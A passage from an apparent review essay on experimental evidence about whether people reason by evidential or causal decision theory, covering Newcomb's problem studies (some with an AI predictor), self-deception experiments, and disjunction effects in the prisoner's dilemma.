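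Some people were more confident in the AI than that, and if they were following EDT, they should have been the ones who took one box. But one-boxers and two-boxers gave the AI similar accuracy ratings, and the difference was not statistically significant either for people who had chatted with the bot or for those who hadn't. Having a predictor made people more willing to take one box, but its perceived accuracy apparently mattered little. This is evidence against even an as-if version of EDT for these participants, but it isn't very strong, because people are not used to expressing such beliefs as numbers.

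Naito and Shirado compared several statistical models of the choices in study 2. A purely evidential model fitted better than a purely causal one, and a mixture of the two fitted slightly better still. But the causal model implies the same rate of one-boxing with an AI as with a random device, so anything that made people take one box more often with the AI, not just evidential reasoning, would count against it. Naito and Shirado also estimated that people gave more weight to evidential reasoning with the AI (0.68) than with the random device (0.44), but the uncertainty was large, and the estimated probability of a real difference was 83%.

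One participant normally preferred a safe reward but decided, by reasoning close to EDT, that if the AI was accurate, the only way to do well was to commit to Box B. But three of the six one-boxers whom Naito and Shirado quote were trying to do the opposite of what the AI expected. This plan made no sense, because if the AI had expected them to take both boxes, Box B was empty and they would get nothing. They made this mistake even though all participants had passed a comprehension check. The random condition doesn't reveal this sort of error, because it used a wheel and gave participants no prediction to defy, so evidential reasoning may account for only part of the increase.

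Asimov's reason for taking both boxes doesn't seem to be common. Naito and Shirado found no association between people's choices and their beliefs about free will or determinism. One-boxers did tend to be more willing to take risks and to know more about AI.

Study 3 used hypothetical but more ordinary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, and it makes offers only to candidates it predicts will not interview elsewhere. You then choose whether to accept another company's interview or decline it, and declining is the one-box choice. Across three such stories, people made the one-box choice 27% of the time when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when human experts had, and 11% when nobody had predicted anything. The effect therefore does not depend on believing that AI has special powers.

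In study 4, people played five rounds for money and saw the result of each. The AI always predicted one box for some people and two for others, so taking both boxes paid $1 more in every round. One-boxing stayed about as common as before in the first group, where people who took only Box B kept finding $3 in it and had little reason to suspect that they were missing a dollar. It became less common in the second group as people slowly learned from losing, but 31% still took one box in the last round, about twice the rate with a random generator in study 2.

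### Can anyone predict the choice?

With the standard prizes, the predictor in Newcomb's problem only needs to be right slightly more than half the time, so a real one may be possible. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* describes an attempt to build one. The researchers recorded how participants moved the mouse while reading the instructions and choosing, and used the movements to predict each decision before the person made it, with 73% accuracy. The movements also suggested that people hesitated between the two options, as one would expect if Joyce is right that the problem leaves people torn.

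But a predictor can be accurate overall without being able to tell individuals apart. If 73% of participants made the same choice, a program that always guessed that choice would be right 73% of the time. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker making a similar point about his own first reaction to the problem. Stalnaker thought it obvious that one should take both boxes, and assumed that a predictor could be right 90% of the time by expecting everyone to do so.

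A choice is evidence only if the predictor does better than chance with both one-boxers and two-boxers. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on their participants' earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too optimistic, because Shafir and Tversky picked the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on, but he considers a usefully accurate predictor quite feasible.

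### Why do people take one box?

The simplest explanation for one-boxing is evidential reasoning, and the letters to Gardner leave little doubt that some people reason that way. A rival explanation is that people suspect, perhaps without quite noticing, that their choice affects what is in the box. Greene and colleagues cite the philosopher Dilip Ninan's argument that anyone facing the problem should give this possibility at least a small probability, and that this is enough for CDT to recommend taking one box.

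How small depends on the prizes. Let c be the probability that the choice controls the contents, S the sure amount and L the possible large one. If the choice does control the contents, one box gains L − S; if it doesn't, one box loses S. One box is therefore better under CDT when

c × (L − S) > (1 − c) × S, or c > S / L.

With the standard prizes, c only has to exceed 0.1%. It had to exceed 8% in Shafir and Tversky's experiment and 33% in Naito and Shirado's, where people played for $1 and $3. A slight doubt about causation could explain one-boxing on Greene and colleagues' game show, but not in Naito and Shirado's experiment. People there would need a serious belief in their influence, or some other reason, to one-box.

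Some people seem to have such a belief. In Naito and Shirado's job story, one participant declined the other interview to avoid jeopardising an offer the company had already decided on.

Ninan also argues that one-boxers are not responding to evidence as such, because people are not similarly tempted in medical cases with the same structure. In Gardner's column, Nozick describes a man who may have inherited a fatal gene that also gives people a scholarly temperament. The man decides to become a baseball player instead of an academic because that would make it less likely that he has the gene. Nozick expected everyone to find this reasoning "perfectly wild". Defenders of EDT can answer as they do in the smoker case, since the man already knows how scholarly he is.

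Shafir and Tversky's own explanation was quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence the outcome although they don't believe they can. They linked this to a more general failure, which they also saw in the prisoner's dilemma, to think through each possibility separately when the facts are unknown. Someone may take only the opaque box when they can't see inside it, even though they would take both boxes if they could see that it held the million, and also if they could see that it was empty.

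Greene and colleagues propose something similar, a tacit rule of thumb that treats two things as causally connected whenever they are very strongly correlated. People who use the rule need not consciously believe in backward causation. This explanation is hard to distinguish from quasi-magical thinking, although it specifies what triggers the tendency. It also implies that the tendency should weaken when people are reminded that the contents may not match the choice, and experiment 2 may have included such a reminder.

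People may also overlook the outcomes in which the predictor is wrong. Someone who considers only correct predictions compares $1 million with $1,000 and takes one box without weighing any probabilities. EDT would recommend the same choice if the predictor were perfect, but this person is neither reasoning evidentially nor assuming that their choice influences the prediction. Greene and colleagues suspect that this oversight affected their experiment 1 and the earlier studies.

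These explanations imply different choices when the predictor is mediocre. With the standard prizes, people who follow EDT should still take one box at 60% accuracy. The rule of thumb applies only when the correlation is very strong, so people should no longer use it, and they would find it hard to overlook errors that happen 40% of the time. But Shafir and Tversky gave all their participants a single, impressive record of past predictions, as did Greene and colleagues, while Naito and Shirado gave no record.

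## Do people treat their own acts as causes or as signs?

It is hard to know what people believe about the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Psychologists have also studied the question without a predictor, by describing an act and an outcome that are correlated only because they share a cause, and seeing whether people choose the act in the hope of getting the outcome. People mostly don't, at least when the choice is clearly theirs. But many people keep an arm in cold water longer after hearing that doing so is a sign of a healthy heart, and then deny that they were trying to.

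### Seeing an act and doing it

Suppose that a hardy constitution (G) makes people fond of winter swimming (A) and also helps them live to 85. The swimming itself does nothing for anyone's lifespan. Half the population is hardy, and 80% of hardy people swim, compared with 20% of everyone else. Anyone who sees a stranger climb out of a freezing lake should then infer that the stranger is probably hardy:

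P(G | A) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

Now suppose a researcher picks people by lottery and makes them swim. Only half of these swimmers are hardy, as in the general population, so P(G | do(A)) = 0.5. Pearl calls the reasoning behind this "graph surgery". One draws the causal relations as arrows, deletes every arrow that points into the act, and leaves the rest alone. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives the example of the American draft lottery, which put men in the army regardless of the social background that usually leads men to enlist. Economists could therefore use it to estimate the effects of military service.

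If 60% of hardy people and 20% of others reach 85, then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 52% of swimmers do, and only 28% of non-swimmers. Suppose someone who hates cold water is deciding whether to take up swimming. If she applies the population figures to herself, the difference of 24 percentage points counts in favour of swimming under EDT. Under CDT, her chance of reaching 85 is 40% whatever she does, so she should not take it up. What people do in her position depends partly on whether they see their own choice as like the stranger's swim or like the lottery.

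### Choice as intervention

Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, proposed that people see their own choice as being like the lottery. They argued that people deliberate by building a simplified causal model of the situation and imagining an intervention in it. This amounts to claiming that people deliberate as CDT prescribes. Meek and Glymour had already argued in 1994 that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions, and Hitchcock (2016) later extended their analysis to decisions involving crystal balls and time travellers.

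Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions*, tested the account in four experiments. In experiments 1 and 2, participants based their choices on a scenario's causal structure, not on the statistical relation between acts and outcomes. In experiments 3 and 4, they treated choices and interventions similarly, and seemed to use causal models to predict the outcome of each option.

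In an earlier study by the same pair, *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures* (Nichols and Danks, 2007), participants learned that an act was correlated with a desirable result. Some read that the act caused the result, and others read that an unobserved factor caused both. The paper reports that people wanted to perform the act when it was a cause and were comparatively indifferent when it wasn't. Someone who relied on the correlation alone would have wanted to perform it in both cases.

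In these scenarios, however, the experimenters told people what caused what. Telling someone that a third factor explains a correlation comes close to telling them that the act is useless. Nichols and Danks therefore had 48 students at Carnegie Mellon University learn the causes for themselves. The students saw 48 cases of plants treated with fertiliser 1, fertiliser 2, both or neither. Plants bloomed 75% of the time with fertiliser 1 and never without it, and fertiliser 2 made no difference. The students then chose one fertiliser to apply and won $1 if the plant bloomed. Forty-five chose fertiliser 1. In a harder version, where both fertilisers worked but one worked much better, 39 chose the stronger one.

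The students did this without accurate beliefs about the strength of each cause. On a scale from −100 (always prevents blooming) to 100 (always produces it), they rated the useless fertiliser −23 on average. But nearly all chose the fertiliser they had rated higher.

This experiment can't distinguish EDT from CDT because Nichols and Danks made the two fertilisers uncorrelated, so P(bloom | fertiliser 1) and P(bloom | do(fertiliser 1)) are both 0.75. An experiment that could distinguish them would need the useless fertiliser to be a sign of something else that helps plants bloom, such as good soil that participants can't see. One could then ask whether participants would pay a few cents to apply the useless fertiliser.

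In *Repeated causal decision making*, by Hagmayer and Meder, participants made the same kind of decision many times and saw the results. They used the feedback to form a causal model, even when they started without a hypothesis, and used that model to adapt their choices when the decision problem changed. This counts against the idea that people just remember what usually followed each act, a shortcut that might have made them resemble EDT.

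Saito and Shimazaki (2010), in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, described a common cause with two effects and asked participants to estimate probabilities. Participants gave estimates for three cases: given that someone had deliberately chosen an act, given an intervention, and given only an observation. Estimates for chosen acts resembled those for interventions, as Hagmayer and Sloman's theory predicts. However, they did not change when the researchers varied how common the cause was. In a second experiment, which varied the strength of the causal links, participants neglected the common cause.

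Taken literally, CDT requires these numbers. If 80% of the population were hardy instead of 50%, a randomly chosen person's chance of reaching 85 would rise from 40% to 52%. Saito and Shimazaki's participants apparently followed the arrows and ignored the quantities. Ignoring them often does no harm, because a larger share of hardy people improves the reluctant swimmer's prospects equally whether she swims or not. It would matter if swimming were dangerous for people who aren't hardy, since she would then need to know how likely she was to be one of them. So in simple cases people may choose as CDT recommends without computing anything like its formula.

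People also bring their own causal beliefs to familiar topics. In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 Americans four questions about health and saving for retirement. People who received no causal information answered correctly 61.6% of the time. Accuracy was 53.5% with a written causal explanation and 50.1% with a diagram, although the researchers had designed both to point to the right answer. Participants mentioned side effects, how hard a change would be to keep up, and their own experience. So if someone in an experiment chooses winter swimming, they may be doubting the experimenter's statement that swimming does no good rather than reasoning evidentially.

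### The cold-water experiment

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984), in which 38 undergraduates kept a forearm in circulating cold water until the pain became too much. According to *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010), the experimenters then told the students that some people are born with a heart condition that shortens life, and that doctors can detect it from how exercise affects tolerance of cold. They told some students that a bad heart increases tolerance after exercise, and told the others that it reduces tolerance. They also showed the students charts of life expectancy for each type of heart. The students then pedalled an exercise bike for a minute and repeated the cold-water test.

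Most students' tolerance changed in the direction that indicated a good heart. According to the Stanford University News Service, most also denied having made a conscious effort to change it. Staying in the water doesn't give anyone a better heart, so CDT provides no reason for the shift. The students who had to endure more pain to get the good sign are the more telling group, since anyone might welcome an excuse to take their arm out early. (A companion experiment concerned voting, where a person's act may be a sign of what other people will do.)

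There are other possible explanations. Most undergraduates presumably assume that their hearts are healthy, so after hearing how a healthy heart responds, they may have expected their tolerance to change, and expectations can alter how much something hurts. They may also have wanted to look healthy to the experimenter. Repeating the test with a trait that people believe they have but don't care about would help separate expectation from the wish for good news, because only expectation would still have an effect.

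Expectation can't explain everyone's behaviour, though. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec point out that a significant minority of the students admitted in the debriefing that they had tried to influence the result. These students were pessimistic about their hearts and, reasonably, took no comfort from a good sign they had produced themselves.

EDT has trouble explaining these students as well. Someone who knows she is holding out only because of the charts has little reason to regard the extra seconds as evidence about her heart. If they aren't evidence, EDT gives her no reason to endure them. The students who denied trying fit EDT better, but only because they mistook the result of their own effort for a sign of their bodies' condition.

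### Managing the news

David Lewis objected in 1981 that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news and so "commends the ostrich as rational". He meant that EDT can recommend acting for the sake of good news about something the agent can't change. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that he was right but that Newcomb's problem, the case he used, doesn't prove it. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box in that problem, as EDT does, yet its expected utility formula gives no weight to news about things the agent doesn't control.

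They offer a different case, in which kidnappers toss a fair coin in private and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, a light flashes in each of two rounds. It matches the coin 90% of the time, with red for tails and green for heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it shows red in any later round, and afterwards the kidnappers erase his memory. He is certain that he always makes the same decision when he sees red. John sees a red light and doesn't know which round he is in.

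If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, the two lights are either red then red or green then red. After two reds, the second of which he rigged himself, torture is still 90% likely. After green then red, the signals cancel out and torture is 50% likely. Paying therefore lowers his confidence that he will be tortured to somewhere between 50% and 90%, and since he cares far more about torture than about a dollar, under EDT he should pay. But paying doesn't affect the coin, so under both CDT and functional decision theory he should keep the dollar.

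The argument depends on a disputed view of what a person with possible memory loss should conclude from seeing a red light now. On a rival view, John learns only that he sees red at least once, and paying is then no better news than not paying. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their reasoning fails if the rival view is correct.

In Isaacs and Levinstein's case, John cares about torture and money, but not about how he feels while he waits. A real prisoner might well pay a dollar to feel calmer, and this would be rational under CDT, since paying would cause the calm. Similarly, a student in the cold-water experiment who wants to feel reassured about her heart can cause that feeling by keeping her arm in the water, provided she doesn't realize that this is why she is doing it. To tell whether people follow EDT, we need to know whether they act in order to have a good heart or to believe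 they have one.

### Acts that reveal something about oneself

Ronit Bodner and Dražen Prelec developed a model of choice in which people value the belief. They call it self-signalling. It applies to a characteristic θ that matters to the person, that she can't observe by introspection, and that her acts may reveal. In Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's version, the total utility of choosing x is

V(x) = u(x, θ₀) + λ Σ v(θ) · p(θ | x).

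The first term is the ordinary utility of x for someone whose characteristic really has the value θ₀. In the sum, v(θ) is how pleasant or painful it would be to discover that the characteristic has the value θ, and p(θ | x) is how likely that value seems to her after she has done x. λ is how much she cares about such discoveries.

Her inference p(θ | x) depends on how well she understands her own motives. Suppose the reluctant swimmer would get 10 units of pleasure from learning that she was hardy and none from learning that she wasn't. A swim costs her 2 units of discomfort, and λ is 1. If she takes her acts at face value, swimming makes her 80% confident that she is hardy, and staying dry makes her 20% confident. Swimming is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 and staying dry is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she swims and feels better about herself.

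Now suppose she is fully aware of the motive and knows that anyone in her position would swim for the sake of the sign, hardy or not. Swimming then leaves her at 50%. She may still do better to swim, because staying dry would look like proof that she wasn't hardy. Swimming is worth 5 − 2 = 3 and staying dry is worth 0, so she swims, which avoids the bad news but doesn't reassure her. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec give the example of a doctoral student who has made little progress. If the student says "I will finish on schedule", she convinces nobody, including herself, but saying the opposite would be all too believable. The students in the cold-water experiment who admitted trying, and remained pessimistic, may have been in a similar position.

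Like EDT, this model uses probabilities conditional on the act. But under EDT the swimmer counts the long life that swimming indicates, while under self-signalling she counts the pleasure of thinking herself hardy. If she knew that she would forget the swim before she could draw any conclusion from it, self-signalling would give her no reason to swim, but EDT would give her the same reason as before, because P(o | a) does not depend on what she will remember.

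Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested the model with 85 Princeton students, none of whom knew Korean. The students classified 100 Korean characters as looking more "male" or "female", and earned two cents whenever they agreed with the majority of an earlier group. They then went through the same characters in a new order, guessing whether each one would be male or female before it appeared and classifying it again once they saw it. Each accurate guess and each accurate classification earned two cents. In one group, the three most accurate guessers would also win $40, and in the other, the three most accurate classifiers would.

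A student who has guessed "male" and then sees a female-looking character can admit the mistake or decide that the character looks male after all. Changing the classification lets the student feel closer to winning the bonus, though it can't make the guess correct and will probably cost two cents. In the group with the bonus for guessing, students reversed their original classification to fit the guess in 23.4% of trials and reversed it against the guess in 8.6%. In the group with the bonus for classifying, the figures were 18.3% and 11.7%.

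Guessing "male" might by itself make a character look more male, but that wouldn't explain why the gap more than doubled when the bonus depended on guesses. But the students with a bonus for classifying had more reason to look carefully, which could explain part of the difference. Confidence was highest among students who deceived themselves moderately. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that these students were unaware of their self-deception, so their answers still reassured them.

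Self-signalling may also affect what people buy. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec cite work by Dhar and Wertenbroch, who found that shoppers would pay relatively more for a virtuous product, such as apples, when the alternatives included cookies. Choosing apples is a sign of self-control only when some of the alternatives are less wholesome.

### Denying the effort

The same people can treat a choice of fertiliser as an intervention and their own endurance as a symptom. To explain this, Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman propose in *Effort denial in self-deception* that people are unsure how far they chose an act freely and how far factors outside their control caused it, so they partly believe each explanation. Self-deceivers give more weight to whichever explanation suits them.

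A small calculation shows how this would work. Let w be the weight that a swimmer gives to the idea that her swim just happened, as an expression of her constitution. Her confidence that she is hardy is then

w × 0.8 + (1 − w) × 0.5.

If she admits that she swam in order to produce the sign, w is 0 and she learns nothing. If she puts w at 0.5, her confidence rises to 65%. She therefore benefits from doing more while claiming to have tried less.

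People routinely make the inference that she has to avoid. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a study by Morris and Larrick in which participants read an essay in favour of Fidel Castro. When they learned that the writer had been assigned a side at random, they became much less confident that the writer liked Castro, because the assignment could also explain the essay. Effort would likewise help explain a good performance, so a person who wants the performance to be a good sign has a motive for not noticing the effort. Ambuehl and colleagues add that people generally lower their confidence less in such cases than Bayes' rule requires, which makes self-deception easier.

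In Fernbach and colleagues' first experiment, women heard that pain tolerance was linked to the future quality of their skin. They changed their tolerance in the favourable direction, yet their ratings of their own effort implied that they had tried to change it in the opposite direction. A second experiment found the same pattern when people searched for hidden pictures, a task that supposedly revealed their self-control. These ratings are more informative than a simple denial of effort because they were wrong in the direction that would make the evidence look better. Still, the participants may have been misleading the experimenters and not themselves.

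If the account is right, self-deception should be harder when people can see exactly what they did. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) tested this in four experiments. Participants heard that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence, then tracked dots as quickly as they could. They shifted their speed in the flattering direction when feedback on their performance used vague terms, but not when it gave precise values. The effect did not depend on how diagnostic the feedback was.

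EDT does not predict this pattern. An agent following it should respond to how strongly an act indicates a good outcome, and a precise measurement is usually at least as good a sign as a vague one. Participants' behavior seemed to depend on whether they could regard their speed as something that had happened to them.

This explains much of the conflict between the two sets of experiments. Endurance and speed are matters of degree and limited by the body, so it is easy to be unsure how much of a performance was deliberate. People have no such doubt about picking a fertiliser or a box, so effort denial is a poor explanation of one-boxing. One-boxers who reason evidentially must be treating a choice they know was deliberate as a sign.

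### The tickle defence

Hagmayer and Sloman's results look like evidence against EDT as a description of how people decide. Defenders of EDT can reply as they do in the case of the smoker with the harmful gene. The smoker already feels the desire to smoke, and so learns nothing more about whether they have the gene by acting on it. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence, after the felt urge, or "tickle".

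Suppose that a hardy constitution leads to swimming only by giving people a liking for cold water. Ninety per cent of hardy people have the liking, and 10% of others do. People who have it swim with probability 0.875, and people who don't swim with probability 0.125. These figures produce the same 80% and 20% as before. Write T for the liking. Then

P(G | T, A) = P(G | T, not A) = P(G | T) = 0.9.

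A woman who notices that she likes cold water is 90% confident that she is hardy, whether or not she swims. If she notices that she doesn't like it, she is 10% confident that she is hardy, again whether or not she swims. With this much self-knowledge, she has no reason under EDT to swim to get evidence that she is hardy, so she chooses as an agent following CDT would.

The defence depends on how well people know themselves. Suppose people can tell with 80% accuracy whether they have the liking. Someone who thinks she has it should be about 87% confident of being hardy if she swims and 39% if she doesn't, a gap of 48 percentage points. For someone who knows nothing about her own tastes, the gap is 60 points, so mediocre introspection removes little of an act's diagnostic value. Even at 99% accuracy, a gap of about 5 points remains. Bodner and Prelec's model assumes that people can't observe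 the characteristic at all, and this form of the defence fails wherever that is true.

A person may also know why she is choosing. The 80% figure describes people who swim because they enjoy it, not people who swim because they have read about the correlation. If she swims because of the correlation, her swim may provide little evidence about her constitution, even if she is unsure of her own tastes. It may still provide some, because hardy people would presumably find it easier to swim for a bad reason too. Likewise, a healthy heart might make it easier to fake the signs of one.

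The defence assumes that once someone knows the common cause, learning about one of its effects gives her no further evidence about another. Ambuehl and colleagues report that people regularly violate this principle when they reason about events they merely observe. Park and Sloman asked participants to estimate how likely an effect was, given that its cause had occurred. When participants also learned that another effect of the same cause was absent, their average estimate fell from 75.8 to 66.5 if a single mechanism linked the cause to both effects, but only from 75.1 to 72.0 if the mechanisms were different.

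These participants may have been reasonable, because they may have suspected that the shared mechanism had failed, a possibility the stated causal model left out. But a woman who likes cold water could reason similarly about herself. If she can't bring herself to swim, her constitution may not be so hardy, however she feels about the lake. Under EDT, the evidence her choice gives about her constitution, beyond what her feelings show, would be a reason to swim.

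So the tickle defence can't guarantee that evidential choosers will behave like causal ones. Saito and Shimazaki's results, however, do defend EDT against Hagmayer and Sloman's experiments. Their participants, asked for probabilities given a deliberately chosen act, gave roughly the answers they gave for interventions. If people think their choice isn't evidence about its usual causes, EDT and CDT recommend the same act, and a causal-looking choice is consistent with both. The two-boxers in Greene and colleagues' second experiment may have thought this way too.

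The belief that one's choices are interventions is open to question. Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* that "intervention" is a technical term and that a genuine choice need not meet its definition. A person can be free to take one box or two even if her character influences which she takes. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, likewise treat the claim that actions are interventions as an assumption that a careful decision maker would want to justify. The assumption is mostly a convenience for CDT, which ignores the evidence an act provides anyway. But an EDT agent who wrongly made the assumption would miss evidence that, under EDT, should affect the choice.

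EDT is therefore consistent with the causal experiments, but they give it little support. CDT predicts that people will skip an act that has no effect, even if they see it as a good sign. EDT predicts this only for people who don't see the act as a good sign, and researchers have rarely measured that belief and the choice together. A more informative test would need participants who accept that an act has no effect, know that they are choosing it freely, and still see it as a good sign. If they gave something up to do it and expected no pleasure from the good news, their behavior would be hard to explain except as evidential choice. The cold-water students don't meet these conditions, because most of them denied making an effort, and those who admitted it no longer believed the sign.

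## Do people take their own choice as evidence of what others will choose?

Someone who decides to vote, or to cooperate with a stranger, may conclude that similar people are deciding the same way. Psychologists call this social projection. Many people do it, and those who do it more are more likely to cooperate and to say that they will vote, but psychologists disagree about whether projection is the reason. Evidential reasoning should be easiest to see in people who care only about their own payoff, but they show little sign of it.

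### The voter's illusion

One vote almost never decides a large election, so CDT gives a person who cares only about the result little reason to vote. EDT could give her a much stronger reason. Suppose her party has 4 million supporters, and deciding to vote makes her expect their turnout to be one percentage point higher. Under EDT, she should then count about 40,000 extra votes for her party as a reason to vote.

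In the companion to their cold-water experiment, Quattrone and Tversky tested whether people respond to this kind of evidence by giving 315 students one of two theories about which voters decide an election. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a page of graduate students' notes on the paper, describes the scenario. The students imagined supporting Party A in a fictional country where two parties had 4 million supporters each and another 4 million people were independents. Some read that both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the result. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party with the better turnout would win.

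A student's vote adds one vote to Party A's total under either theory, but only the second theory makes her decision to vote a sign that Party A will win. Students who read the second theory were more likely to say they would vote than students who read the first.

EDT predicts this difference, but the students were answering a hypothetical question, and saying yes required no effort. The second theory also implies that victory depends on people like them, which may have made voting feel more like a duty. Some may even have believed they had real influence, since, according to Wikisum, students who read the second theory were more likely to think their decision would affect other supporters.

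*Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis* (Toma and Woltin, 2012) cites research by Acevedo and Krueger in which how strongly people projected their own choices onto others predicted whether they intended to vote. EDT would explain this, but the link could also run the other way. Someone who has already decided to vote, perhaps out of duty, may assume that like-minded people will do the same.

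### When the other player's move is known

The prisoner's dilemma allows a sharper test, because once an experimenter tells a player what the other has done, the player's own choice is no longer evidence about it. In Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty*, participants played a series of one-off games, apparently against other people. Usually they chose without knowing the other player's move, but sometimes they learned it first. *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games* (Busemeyer, Asano and Lu, 2025) reports that they cooperated 37% of the time when they did not know the other's move, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 3% when they knew the other had defected. A quarter of the time, they defected in both known cases but cooperated in the unknown one. Psychologists call this pattern the disjunction effect.

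EDT predicts exactly that reversal for a player who projects strongly enough. Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang (2006), in *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects*, give an example in which each player gets 20 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 25 and a lone cooperator 5. If a player thinks the other will match her choice 80% of the time, then under EDT

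- cooperating is worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17, and
- defecting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 25 = 13.

If she learns that the other player has cooperated, she gets 20 for cooperating and 25 for defecting. If she learns that the other has defected, she gets 5 for cooperating and 10 for defecting. Her own choice is no longer evidence of anything she doesn't know, so she defects in both cases. An agent following CDT would defect in both cases too, and also when the other player's choice is unknown.

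Other motives for cooperating fit the pattern less well. In this game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 5 and raises the other player's by 15, whatever the other does. Anyone who values the other's payoff at more than a third of their own would therefore cooperate in all three cases. Someone who matches the other's cooperation would cooperate most readily after learning that the other had cooperated, but Shafir and Tversky's players usually defected then.

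The result also counts against an updateless reading. Suppose two players follow the same policy, and each is equally likely to be the one who learns the other's move. If the policy is to cooperate when uninformed and also on seeing cooperation, both always get 20. If it is to cooperate when uninformed but defect once informed, each gets 25 half the time and 5 half the time, an average of 15. A player following the evidential version of UDT who saw the situation this way would go on cooperating after learning that the other had cooperated. (The argument fails for a player who thinks that only she will ever receive such information.)

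### Replications

Other researchers have usually found the same tendency, but often in a weaker form. In *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games* (1999), Croson had players predict the other's move instead of telling them what it was. Li and Taplin ran a closer replication in 2002. Busemeyer and colleagues found both sets of results less convincing than the original, so they ran their own experiment with 88 students, who knew they were playing against computer agents.

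Hristova and Grinberg's *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2010) also used a computer opponent, and compared awkward payoffs, such as 106, 94, 41 and 32, with round ones, such as 100, 90, 40 and 30. In *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026), 72 Chinese students played 150 rounds against opponents they believed were real people.

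The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices, converted from defection rates where necessary.

| Experiment | Other's move unknown | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 37 | 16 | 3 |
| Croson (move predicted, not known) | 70 | 68 | 33 |
| Li and Taplin | 40 | 34 | 17 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues (2006) | 34 | 16 | 9 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, awkward payoffs | 27 | 11 | 12 |
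| Hristova and Grinberg, round payoffs | 20 | 16 | 6 |
| *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* | 36 | 30 | 20 |

The comparison between the first two columns matters most for EDT, since a fall in cooperation after learning of defection could simply be retaliation. The difference between those columns is 21 points in the original experiment and 18 in the 2006 replication, but only 2 to 6 in four of the others. It was statistically significant in the 2026 experiment but not with Hristova and Grinberg's round payoffs. Croson's figures need separate treatment because a player who has only predicted the other's move can still regard her own choice as evidence about it.

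The 2006 result is hard to reconcile with several explanations. Players had little reason to be generous to a program, yet they cooperated about as often as Shafir and Tversky's players did. EDT can account for their cooperation only if the players thought the program would choose as they did. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that people may attribute their own way of thinking to computers, but did not measure whether these players did.

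### Evidence, or a failure to think ahead?

Shafir and Tversky thought that some players cooperate when they don't know the other's move because they fail to think through each possibility, a failure they also saw in Newcomb's problem. The reasons for defecting are clear when the other's move is known, but less clear when it isn't. On this view, players may cooperate without taking their own choice as evidence of what the other will choose.

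The disjunction effect also appears where projection plays no part. In another experiment by Tversky and Shafir, described by Busemeyer and colleagues, people decided whether to play a gamble a second time, with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. 69% chose to play again when they knew they had won the first gamble, 59% when they knew they had lost, and only 36% when they didn't know the result. Choosing to play again is not evidence about how the first gamble turned out, so EDT can't explain the drop. Croson also found a disjunction effect in a game that was not a dilemma.

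Another test is to ask players to predict what the other player will do. Stating a prediction gives a player no new information, so her reasons for choosing stay the same under EDT. But in Croson's two experiments, asking for a prediction first cut cooperation from 77.5% to 55% and from 62.5% to 42.5%. Busemeyer and colleagues' 2025 review describes an experiment by Blanco and others (2014) in which one player moved first and the other responded. Asking for predictions instead raised cooperation by first movers in that experiment, from 28% to 55%.

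The payoffs explain the difference. In Blanco's game, a first mover who defected got 10 for certain. One who cooperated got 14 if the second mover also cooperated and 7 otherwise, so cooperating had a higher expected payoff if the chance of the second mover cooperating was above 3/7, or about 43%. Players expected 51% of second movers to cooperate. Given that belief, CDT recommends cooperation in Blanco's game but defection in Croson's. In both experiments, thinking about the other player's behaviour moved people towards the choice that CDT recommends. If people had cooperated in Croson's game because of careful evidential reasoning, asking them about the other player's behaviour should not have reduced their cooperation.

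Hristova and Grinberg's results support the same conclusion. Under EDT, cooperation is worthwhile in all their games if the chance that both players choose the same move is above about 58%, and rounding the payoffs barely changes this threshold. Yet the difference in cooperation rates between players who knew the other's move and players who didn't was 16 percentage points when the payoffs were not round numbers and 4 when they were. Eye-tracking showed that players who knew the other's move looked less at the payoffs it had ruled out. Players who didn't know the move had to compare four payoffs instead of two, and apparently found this harder when the numbers were not round.

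In a second experiment, Hristova and Grinberg also told participants that the computer had fixed all its moves before the session began. When participants didn't know the computer's move, they cooperated 21% of the time with awkward payoffs and 14% with round ones. Neither rate differed significantly from the rate when they knew the computer had cooperated. Hristova and Grinberg take this as a sign that the instruction suppressed quasi-magical thinking. The timing of the computer's moves should not matter to an agent following EDT, provided they match the agent's own moves equally well either way. But the two experiments had only 33 and 27 participants, and the fall from 27% in the first to 21% in the second could easily be chance with groups this small.

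### Krueger's case for social projection

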